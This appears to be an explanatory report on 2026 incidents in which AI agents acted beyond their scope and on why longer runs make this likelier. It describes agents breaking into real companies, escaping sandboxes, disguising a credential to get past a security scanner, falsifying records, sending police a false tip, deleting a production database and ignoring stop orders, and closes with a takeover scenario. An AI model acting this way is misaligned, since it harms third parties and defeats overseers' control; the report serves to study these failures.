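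In AISI's tests, 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) went wrong, a far higher proportion than the six in 141,006 that Anthropic found in its first search. The two figures are hard to compare because Anthropic's total includes every run that might have had internet access, while all of AISI's runs had it. AISI also used a difficult challenge and some of the strongest models available. Neither figure estimates how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

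### Meta, Google and a shared supplier

On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, the company behind Anthropic's four exercises. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the victim's internal systems. At about the same time, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website in another of Irregular's tests. The website's address matched the name of a fictional target, as in the Opus 4.7 incident.

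Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, again during tests by Irregular. It guessed passwords in one case and used publicly available credentials it had found in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time it determined that the company was real. Willison notes that Google had known about the break-ins since July but confirmed them only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said it had not disclosed them earlier because the model had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion itself.

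So models from four developers attacked real companies in tests by the same supplier. These cases are weak evidence of how often testing companies in general make such mistakes, since they may all result from one flawed way of setting up exercises. They do show that the behaviour isn't unique to one developer's training. The number of known cases depends on who has searched old records and chosen to publish the results. Google's case would probably have stayed private if a journalist hadn't asked. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

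## What unintended actions have agents taken outside cybersecurity tests?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face and other companies had originally been told to hack something. Agents with ordinary jobs have also done things nobody asked for, such as publishing a company's research, sending the police a false murder tip and deleting a business's live database. Most of these actions did less damage than the break-ins, but the agents' jobs were much closer to what customers use agents for.

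### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and was letting staff use it on a limited, monitored basis. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes behaviour during this internal use that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

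In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It came up with a better schedule for shrinking the training updates, which improved the result significantly. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked access to outside sites, so it looked for a weakness, found one after an hour, and opened a public request to add its code to the contest.

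The order to use only Slack carried more authority than the contest's rules because it came from the people in charge of the run, while the rules were general text for anyone who enters. The model may have treated the rules as part of the task, which would have made a result posted only to Slack seem incomplete. That would explain why it tried to use GitHub, but not why it broke out of the sandbox, since the blocked connection was a second sign that the work should stay inside it. Earlier OpenAI models gave up on the GitHub step. OpenAI describes them as less persistent, but they also failed to find a weakness, so part of the difference may be due to skill.

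OpenAI quickly closed the request but could not take the research back, because other entrants had already seen the method. The contest benefited, with six successive record-setting entries citing the method. One of them was by Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest.

In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved in private submissions, and it tried to get their solutions from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the first attempt. The model then disguised the credential and wrote, both to the user and in its chain of thought, that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

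OpenAI paused internal access because of incidents like these. Many of its controls checked one action at a time, and a series of individually acceptable steps could lead to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI changed the model's training and monitoring, then replayed some of the earlier situations to test the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more, but still missed some actions that OpenAI judged low in severity. For example, while looking for a missing resource, the model logged in to its owner's other machines without a good reason. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. On another occasion, when its commands kept hanging, it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. After these tests, OpenAI restored limited access.

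In the post, OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of safeguards since staff regained access several weeks earlier. OpenAI published the post the same day it contacted Hugging Face about the attack. This statement covered internal use of one model, not the cybersecurity tests where the attack began.

### Anthropic's October report

In its September reassessment of the four break-ins, Anthropic called such misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack. A month later it published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes milder cases from a wider range of work. Anthropic puts them in four groups:

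- using a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- getting around limits in the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relays several examples from the report. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, it exploited a flaw on the university's server and ran commands there. Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, the same model queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

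Anthropic attributes most of these cases to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. OpenAI uses the same word for its long-running model. The word fits what the models did in both companies' cases, but it doesn't explain why they behave this way.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but has not named the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. The September judgment may therefore still hold for break-ins as severe as the earlier ones. But running commands on a university's server without permission, as happened during a scientific analysis, is also a break-in,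 though a small one.

### The false police tip

The October report describes one case that did not involve persistence. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

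Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Claude's tip to the police was still out of scope, because a sensible person would know not to send them invented evidence. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. This is plausible, since the page was random and entering harmless text in another form would have served the task just as well.

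The police found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They saw no sign of a breach of their systems, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Most of that delay was in detection, although Claude had made no attempt to hide the tip. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* also gives that date, but a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October.

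*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of transcripts that it began in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests and later expanded to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic first looked for incidents as severe as the earlier break-ins and, when it found no more, looked for less severe ones. It is still scanning a much larger pool of transcripts, including those from its own internal use of Claude.

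Other developers' agents have caused incidents too. According to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in September. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board while solving tasks, and made some of their edits under a name that imitated an administrator's. Transluce, an AI oversight lab, keeps a log of agent activity on the public internet called *Incident Investigations*, which covers models from companies that have disclosed less. In a post there from 14 October, a volunteer reports that during public benchmark runs, agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get past website checks meant to keep bots out. The post does not establish that any attempt succeeded.

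### The PocketOS database

Agents in commercial products have done damage that their owners noticed at once. In April 2026, one deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in an X post under the name lifeof_jer, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

By Crane's account, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a problem with login credentials during a routine task, searched the company's files and found an access token for Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the database. The single command took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups on that volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* adds that the company had not realized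 the token allowed such a deletion.

Railway's response supports the central claim. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* says that Railway reported recovering the data and added a delay to deletions. The permanent harm was therefore smaller than early coverage implied. A news story in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, said months of data had been wiped out. The remaining harm seems to have been the interruption, which OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts at 30 hours.

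The agent's supposed confession is weaker evidence. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. The Verge warns against taking this part of the story at face value, since it came from a chatbot. A model confronted with a deleted database can write a convincing apology whether or not it describes what led to the deletion. The model's rules are easier to check than its reasons for breaking them, because the rules would appear in its instructions.

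Sources also disagree about who gave the agent its access. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames a decision to let the agent into the live system. In Crane's account, the agent came across a token that was more powerful than the company knew. The company could have prevented the deletion by storing the token elsewhere, and Railway could have done so by asking for confirmation, but neither failure made using the token part of the agent's job. By that account, the agent acted outside its task rather than making an error within it.

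### The deleted inbox

Two months earlier, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, while it was working on her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her messages anyway. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

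Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks, and it had worked well. She attributes the failure to the size of her real inbox, which was much larger and triggered context compaction. The resulting summary left out her instruction to ask first. This is plausible, and OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. But in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue also says that she had removed the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and may have missed some.

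Nearly all of this comes from Yue's own posts, and accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), another AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete emails. Both describe repeated orders to stop. A lost instruction could explain why the agent did not ask before deleting, but not why the later orders failed. Yue's account does not establish whether the agent didn't receive those orders while it was busy or received them and carried on.

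None of these harms required hours of independent work. The PocketOS deletion took seconds, the inbox was emptying faster than Yue could reach her computer, and the police tip required one short form. An agent can therefore take serious out-of-scope actions without a long run, and one that holds a powerful credential can do great damage with a single command. The inbox case is less clear-cut, because the amount of text the agent had to read may have caused the failure, even though the deletions were quick.

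### METR's catalogue

News stories favour dramatic or embarrassing incidents. METR tries to list incidents more systematically in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which it began for a wider report on risks from frontier AI. In June 2026, the list contained 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

METR rates each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception measures what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Both scales have four tiers, defined by how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it defeats routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.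 Claude Opus 4.7 then scores the incidents within each tier, based on how hard the same act would have been for a person (for overreach) or how hard it would have been to discover reliably (for deception). Seven of the 44 incidents involve Opus 4.7 itself, which makes it an awkward choice to grade them.

The word "knowingly" excludes some out-of-scope actions from METR's list. Claude Haiku's police tip, for example, would probably not qualify, because nothing suggests that the model knew it was going against Anthropic's wishes.

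Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved some overreach and some deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. The list predates the July attack on Hugging Face, in which some agents did falsify their own records.

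These numbers apply only to the listed incidents, not to agents in general. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests of models' abilities, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it had judged to be cheating. Companies shared two anonymously. METR found the other 24 by searching public documents with an AI agent. Of those 24, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic's share may mostly reflect how much it publishes. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

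### How often does this happen?

To estimate a rate, one needs to know how many times agents did the same kind of work without incident. Developers have those records, and a few have published figures from monitoring them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, lists some of Anthropic's:

| Behaviour by Claude Mythos Preview | Share of completions |
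|---|---|
| Circumventing a restriction | below 0.01% |
| Giving a subagent greater permissions | below 0.01% |
| Clear dishonesty | below 0.0002% |
| Unauthorized data transfer | below 0.0002% |

A completion is normally one response by the model, and a long run may contain hundreds. If each response had an independent 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction, a run of 1,000 responses would have about a 10% chance of at least one circumvention. The same calculation gives 0.2% for unauthorized data transfer. Both results are upper limits, because the published rates are "below" the values used here. The true share of affected runs is probably lower still, since an agent that has started to work around a restriction often takes several such steps in a row.

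Anthropic's search for further break-ins found severe incidents at a much lower rate than the roughly 8% of runs that went wrong in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts, out of 481 million, that showed signs of internet access. The only severe incidents among them were the four already known, which involved seven runs, or fewer than one per million transcripts reviewed. Unlike the institute's tests, many of these transcripts probably gave the model little opportunity or reason to attack anything.

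Anthropic also checked whether its pre-release models had escaped their sandboxes in recent evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no escapes in the evaluations Anthropic ran with its own sandbox tooling. The models exploited several configuration mistakes, but none of these exploits compromised outside systems.

Much less is known about how often agents take milder actions, such as those in the October report. Rijo notes that Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed. The total could be large. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in late September. However, these episodes were still under examination, not confirmed as incidents, and many may turn out to be trivial.

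All the published rates depend on what the monitors catch, and monitoring missed the police tip for ten weeks. The rates are also weak evidence about agents in other companies' products. PocketOS and Yue noticed their losses immediately and chose to publicize them, but a customer whose agent reads a file it shouldn't may never know there is anything to report.

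## Do longer runs lead to more out-of-scope actions, and why?

Longer runs very probably contain more out-of-scope actions, if only because the agent takes more actions overall. It is less certain that each action also becomes riskier as a run goes on. OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigations of the summer's break-ins suggest several reasons why this might happen, and a few controlled studies support some of them. But most of the evidence comes from agents that were stuck, and being stuck both lengthens a run and makes an agent more likely to act outside its scope.

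### More actions, more chances

Suppose that each action has the same probability *p* of being out of scope, and that what happens on one action has no bearing on the next. One action stays in scope with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* actions of a run do so with that probability multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one out-of-scope action is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being out of scope, a run of 50 actions has a 0.5% chance of including at least one out-of-scope action. The run in which Claude Mythos 5 published malware on the public Python registry had 1,881 actions. At the same rate, a run of that length has a chance of about 17%, which is about 34 times the risk for 38 times as many actions. The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an illustration, but any small fixed risk per action adds up in much the same way.

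The assumption of independence fits real runs poorly. According to Anthropic's timeline, Mythos 5 reached the real internet at action 30 and had settled on its plan by action 69. It spent most of the next 1,800 actions carrying out that plan. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 worked on its assigned target for about 1,800 actions, then found the real company and attacked it almost immediately. It attacked the same company in its three other runs. The danger was concentrated at particular moments, such as when a model discovered an open connection or a company with the right name.

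Independence also matters for how long an agent continues after it has left its scope. Anthropic studied this by resampling, which means cutting a run's transcript at a chosen point, letting the model continue from there many times, and counting how often it takes the action in question. Researchers can edit the transcript first, for instance by adding a warning, to see whether the model behaves differently. In continuations of several steps, a Claude model simulates the output of each tool. A grading model classifies the results.

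This comes close to a controlled experiment on a single run, but it has limits. Each continuation includes everything before the cut, so the model may misbehave partly because the transcript already shows it misbehaving. The edits and made-up outputs never quite match the real environment. Anthropic also trusts differences between conditions more than absolute rates, which depend on how strictly the grading model scores.

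The research model that broke into one company's application stopped when it recognized the company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 500 actions about 94% of the time. But if whatever kept it going in one set of ten actions also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

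### Tasks that cannot be done

Agents left their scope far more often when their task had no solution, or none they could find. In OpenAI's ExploitGym test, no model had ever solved 22% of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was thus more than 40 times as likely as any other to come up there. METR also found from the transcripts that the agents that first looked for a way to cheat, and so noticed the other agents, usually had impossible tasks. One agent gave this reason for continuing the attack on Hugging Face: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

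An agent can stop once it solves its task, but if the task is impossible, it may try everything it is allowed to do and still have most of its budget left. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task and turned to more out-of-bounds methods as time went on.

OpenAI's most direct evidence on run length comes from the budgets it gave the agents. To measure the models' full ability, it allowed some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products offer. Agents that could work longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and eventually join the message board. OpenAI chose the budgets, so they did not depend on how a run was going. If agents with large and small budgets had the same mix of tasks, task difficulty can't explain the difference.

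But a larger budget also gave an agent more time to find the message board while the board was active. Once it had found the board, the other agents' influence may have mattered more than the length of the run. Agents that arrived during the attack on Hugging Face joined it very quickly, without first spending days on their own tasks. The budget data show that longer runs led to more participation in this test, but not that an agent working alone would have become more reckless with time.

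Anthropic's replays suggest that some agents leave their scope partly because they have no way to stop. The research model's assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, making the task impossible. Anthropic replayed the run with instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if it could show that the environment had failed. The model quit within four turns every time when the replay began at the point where it found its target gone. When the replay began later, as the model was working out whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

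This difference might mean that the model became more committed as it went on, but it also faced different problems at the two points. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the harness stopped the command for giving up from working.

### Training that rewarded probing

An agent that reaches a dead end can report it or look for a way around it, and training affects which it does. OpenAI found that in some cases it had rewarded agents for finding a way around. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator control of the machine and changed the time from there. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software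 without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward.

When OpenAI searched the reasoning from past training, it found that probing of this kind had become more common during one of the runs that produced the main model in the Hugging Face attack. It was especially frequent when the tools or internet access a task needed were missing or broken. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. These trends fit the idea that the rewards taught the model to probe. But a model also becomes more skilled during training, and it might probe more often just because more of its attempts work.

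*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more direct test of the effect of training. Anthropic deliberately gave a version of Claude Opus 4.8 extra training on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. It then ran this model through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with exploits easy enough that the test measured willingness more than skill. The model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and the seven other production models in the comparison never did. This is the strongest evidence for any of the mechanisms, because the two versions of Opus 4.8 differ mainly in the extra training.

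During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for problems such as tasks that allowed cheating or could not be completed.

Anthropic had also built environments that teach the opposite lesson. In these, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments and one without. It released the version trained without them, partly because staff found that version more usable and partly because Anthropic suspected that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

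All of this can happen in a short run. Training affects how an agent responds to an obstacle, and a long run on a difficult task is likely to contain more obstacles.

### Instructions that fade

Instructions may also affect an agent less as more turns follow them. Anthropic tested how long a reminder of scope stays effective by inserting one into the Mythos 5 transcript near the model's harmful actions. The reminder said that only the systems and accounts named in the task were in scope. Without it, the model never stopped. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three.

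Three turns is a tiny part of an 1,881-action run, so the model had probably not forgotten the reminder. Anthropic suspects what it calls a momentum effect, in which the model continues a course of action because it has already started. Anthropic saw the same pattern in transcripts from the research model and Opus 4.7.

A similar effect appears in ordinary conversations. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites Laban and colleagues (2025), who found that models did 39% worse on average when they received a task's details over several turns. Laban and colleagues attribute this to models answering too early and then relying too heavily on earlier turns, which might contain errors.

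Other studies find a slower decline, over dozens of turns or thousands of words. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models in 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. Even when the models had only one rule to follow, their accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turns and the last.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared rules that require something with rules that forbid something. In 4,416 trials, 12 models worked through a scripted investigation of a faulty web application. Near the start, each model read eight formatting rules. Some required an element, such as an incident number, and others banned one, such as bullet points. One model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time. Repeating the rules restored compliance.

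Scope consists largely of things an agent must not do, so it would be a problem if the agent stopped following prohibitions sooner than requirements. A person checking its work might see it still following the visible requirements and assume it was following the prohibitions too.

Three of the four models for which Gamage has detailed results by rule showed this pattern, but the fourth, Gemma 4, obeyed almost perfectly throughout. Failures increased with the amount of text in the conversation, while the number of turns had almost no effect of its own. Gamage chose formatting rules because safety training does not cover them. Developers do train models not to break into other people's systems, so models may obey that prohibition for longer than a ban on bullet points. Gamage argues that the same process should affect any prohibition, but has not tested this.

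Using a more capable model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) studies agents that move a robot arm around an obstacle. The agent reads the safety constraint near the start of an episode, which can last hundreds of steps. As the text grew, the constraint had less effect on the agent, and switching to a stronger model did not prevent this. Training can help, though. OpenAI trained its long-running model specifically to remember instructions, and the model then followed them for longer.

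Fading instructions are a plausible cause of the inbox deletion, where a summary dropped the instruction to ask first. They can't explain the break-ins in Anthropic's tests, because the instructions there never told Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The reminder experiment suggests that stating a limit might have helped, but that the limit might have needed constant repetition.

### Biased reasoning

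By September, Anthropic had concluded that its models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. Its main evidence is a comparison between Mythos 5 during the run and other copies of the model. Anthropic showed the copies each tool output from the run by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly described incoming evidence as real only about 1% of the time during the run.

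The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because only the copies had to answer the question. During the run, Mythos 5 did not address the question 27% of the time. But it described the evidence as part of a simulation 72% of the time, so when it did address the question, it almost never described the evidence as real.

A fairer comparison uses the part of the research model's run in which it actively tested whether the internet was real. The model interpreted 31% of its evidence from that period as real, while a separate copy judged 66% of the same evidence to be real, a smaller but still large gap. Anthropic replayed this period, and in 75% of the replays the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, so the original error was not an isolated result.

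Anthropic also stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to around 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though evidence that the internet was real had kept accumulating.

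The fall in the rate looks more like an effect of having decided to publish than of judgment getting worse as the run got longer. Most of the fall came within 200 actions of that decision, and the rate then stayed low for more than a thousand actions. Context compaction had no consistent effect. Admissions fell to almost nothing after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second.

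The model's answers also depended on their apparent audience. It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers normally, and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note. Results from interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity, weakly suggest that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. But these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive.

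Changing what Mythos 5 wrote about its environment did not reliably change what it did. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the system was real raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It took out-of-scope actions about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22% of the replays with that statement it searched for a simulated alternative.

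Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but acted as if it had permission. In replays it acted on the company's website about 69% of the time, and a record showing that the business was years old made no real difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and almost all of the remaining actions were just reading pages or data. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Unprompted, the model raised the question of whether it was authorized in only 1.5% of replays.

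Training may have made Mythos 5 too quick to assume that its environment was fake. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes during training that it is in a simulation is usually right. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour toward practice websites by claiming that they were not real.

Milder forms of biased reasoning were more common, appearing in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models. In the largest group, the model's reasoning was that the scoring would not check the rule it was breaking. The rate did not rise during training, and Anthropic has found no single cause.

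### Small steps toward an unapproved result

Some outcomes take many steps, and each step can look harmless or at least excusable, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. The Mythos 5 run shows how an agent can justify a step such as setting up an account to publish the package, because that step is not yet an attack.

In one replay, Anthropic asked the model at action 81 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% and argued that registering a throwaway account was not the harmful act. The same argument would have applied to almost every step until it published the package, more than 1,300 actions later. By then it had almost stopped acknowledging that its actions might do harm. When Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing after admitting possible harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases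 and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Small steps can also add up when an agent makes a mistake early. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail on long tasks, describes agents that understand the general task but miss an exception or a prohibition. Each later command builds on the mistake, until the agent has changed a whole system in the wrong way. The agent never decides to break a rule in these cases, so telling it to be careful may not help.

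Of the proposed mechanisms, this one depends most directly on run length, since it cannot occur in a one-step task. The evidence consists of individual cases, though, which show that it can happen but not how often.

### Open networks and missing safeguards

A simpler explanation is that people set up the tests badly, for example by telling Claude that it had no internet access or by naming a fictional target after a real company. OpenAI's agents ran without the safeguards and instructions that its customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments, those safeguards and instructions cut attacks on infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. Anthropic adds that cybersecurity tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour would show up eventually.

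Out-of-scope actions seem to depend on the model as well as the set-up. Anthropic tested different models in a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model also correctly believed that at least part of the situation was fake. But these problems applied to all the models, so they can't easily explain why Mythos 5 did so much worse than Sonnet 5.

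The set-up still matters a great deal for any one model. Mythos 5 usually stopped after a new reminder, Opus 4.7 stopped when the operator denied it permission, and the research model quit when it had a way to. But better set-ups would not have prevented all of the milder incidents in ordinary work, such as when an agent used a powerful token to delete PocketOS's database.

### Length, difficulty and capability

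Difficult tasks take longer, and more capable models can attempt longer tasks, so it is hard to tell what length does by itself. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, come closest to separating length from difficulty. They ran models at least 30 times on the same tasks and divided the models' errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, but includes variance if its answers change from attempt to attempt. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when all errors are consistent, to 1, when none are.

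For each task, Hägele and colleagues split a model's attempts into a shorter and a longer half, measuring length by the amount of reasoning on science questions and by the number of actions on software tasks. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, though they scored about as well overall. Since both halves came from the same task, its difficulty can't explain the difference.

However, an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets on the science questions, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that length is partly a symptom of problems rather than their cause. OpenAI saw more rule-breaking with larger budgets, but its agents could probe sandboxes and find other agents, which a model answering a science question cannot do.

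Making incoherent errors is also different from leaving scope. The break-ins look more like consistent behaviour than random error, since Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and more than 90% of the agents already active on OpenAI's board joined the attack. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with well-defined goals, but they expect consistent errors to dominate when training rewards the wrong thing. OpenAI's account of its own training fits that description.

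Greater capability can increase the risk by giving a model more routes to out-of-scope actions, as in the NanoGPT case, where OpenAI's earlier models had found no way out of the sandbox. But a more capable model isn't necessarily more willing to use such a route. Anthropic scored 11 of its models for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, using 12 simulated scenarios run five times each. Most older models had median scores of 5 to 7, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both scored 1. Mythos 5.1 was also the most capable model in Anthropic's replays, and generally among the most likely to back off.

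Progress has not been steady. Mythos 5 had a median score of 4, worse than the earlier Mythos Preview's 1. Anthropic has some evidence that training is responsible for the improvement. It took a half-trained Mythos 5 with a median score of 6 and continued training one copy with a broader set of the environments that reward accepting failure. That copy reached a median of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so it had not tuned its training to this test.

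Anthropic is only now adapting its evaluations to include runs of thousands of turns, so the newer models' improved scores do not show that they would behave as well after 1,800 actions on a task they cannot finish.

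## How much do these incidents say about catastrophic risk?

The incidents of 2026 did limited harm, mostly stolen data, deleted records and days of disruption. They matter for catastrophic risk because agents knowingly broke rules, acquired access, worked together and falsified evidence. These are several of the steps required for an AI takeover, in which AI systems would seize control of major institutions and people could not get it back. As far as anyone has found, the agents did these things to pass a test or finish a job, and none was trying to gain lasting power.

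METR and Anthropic both judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-2026 models to be low. METR's main reason was that the models were not capable enough, which may soon change. The risk from later models therefore depends largely on whether greater capability alone would make an agent that pursues only its task catastrophically dangerous, or whether the agent would also need goals that last beyond the task.

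### From overstep to takeover

Ajeya Cotra finds it plausible that AI agents could seize power by first gaining control of the AI company that runs them. Her scenario begins with a rogue deployment, a group of agents running on the company's computers without anyone's knowledge or permission. The group weakens the security and monitoring systems that could expose it. When the company trains a more capable model, the group recruits copies of it and tries to make them serve the group. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to agents, until the group controls the development of new models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those models, and the group could use the models to seize power.

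The incidents give some evidence on six kinds of behaviour that this route would involve:

| Behaviour | Clearest case | Not seen so far |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against known limits | OpenAI's agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and joined in | Knowingly causing harm on a catastrophic scale |
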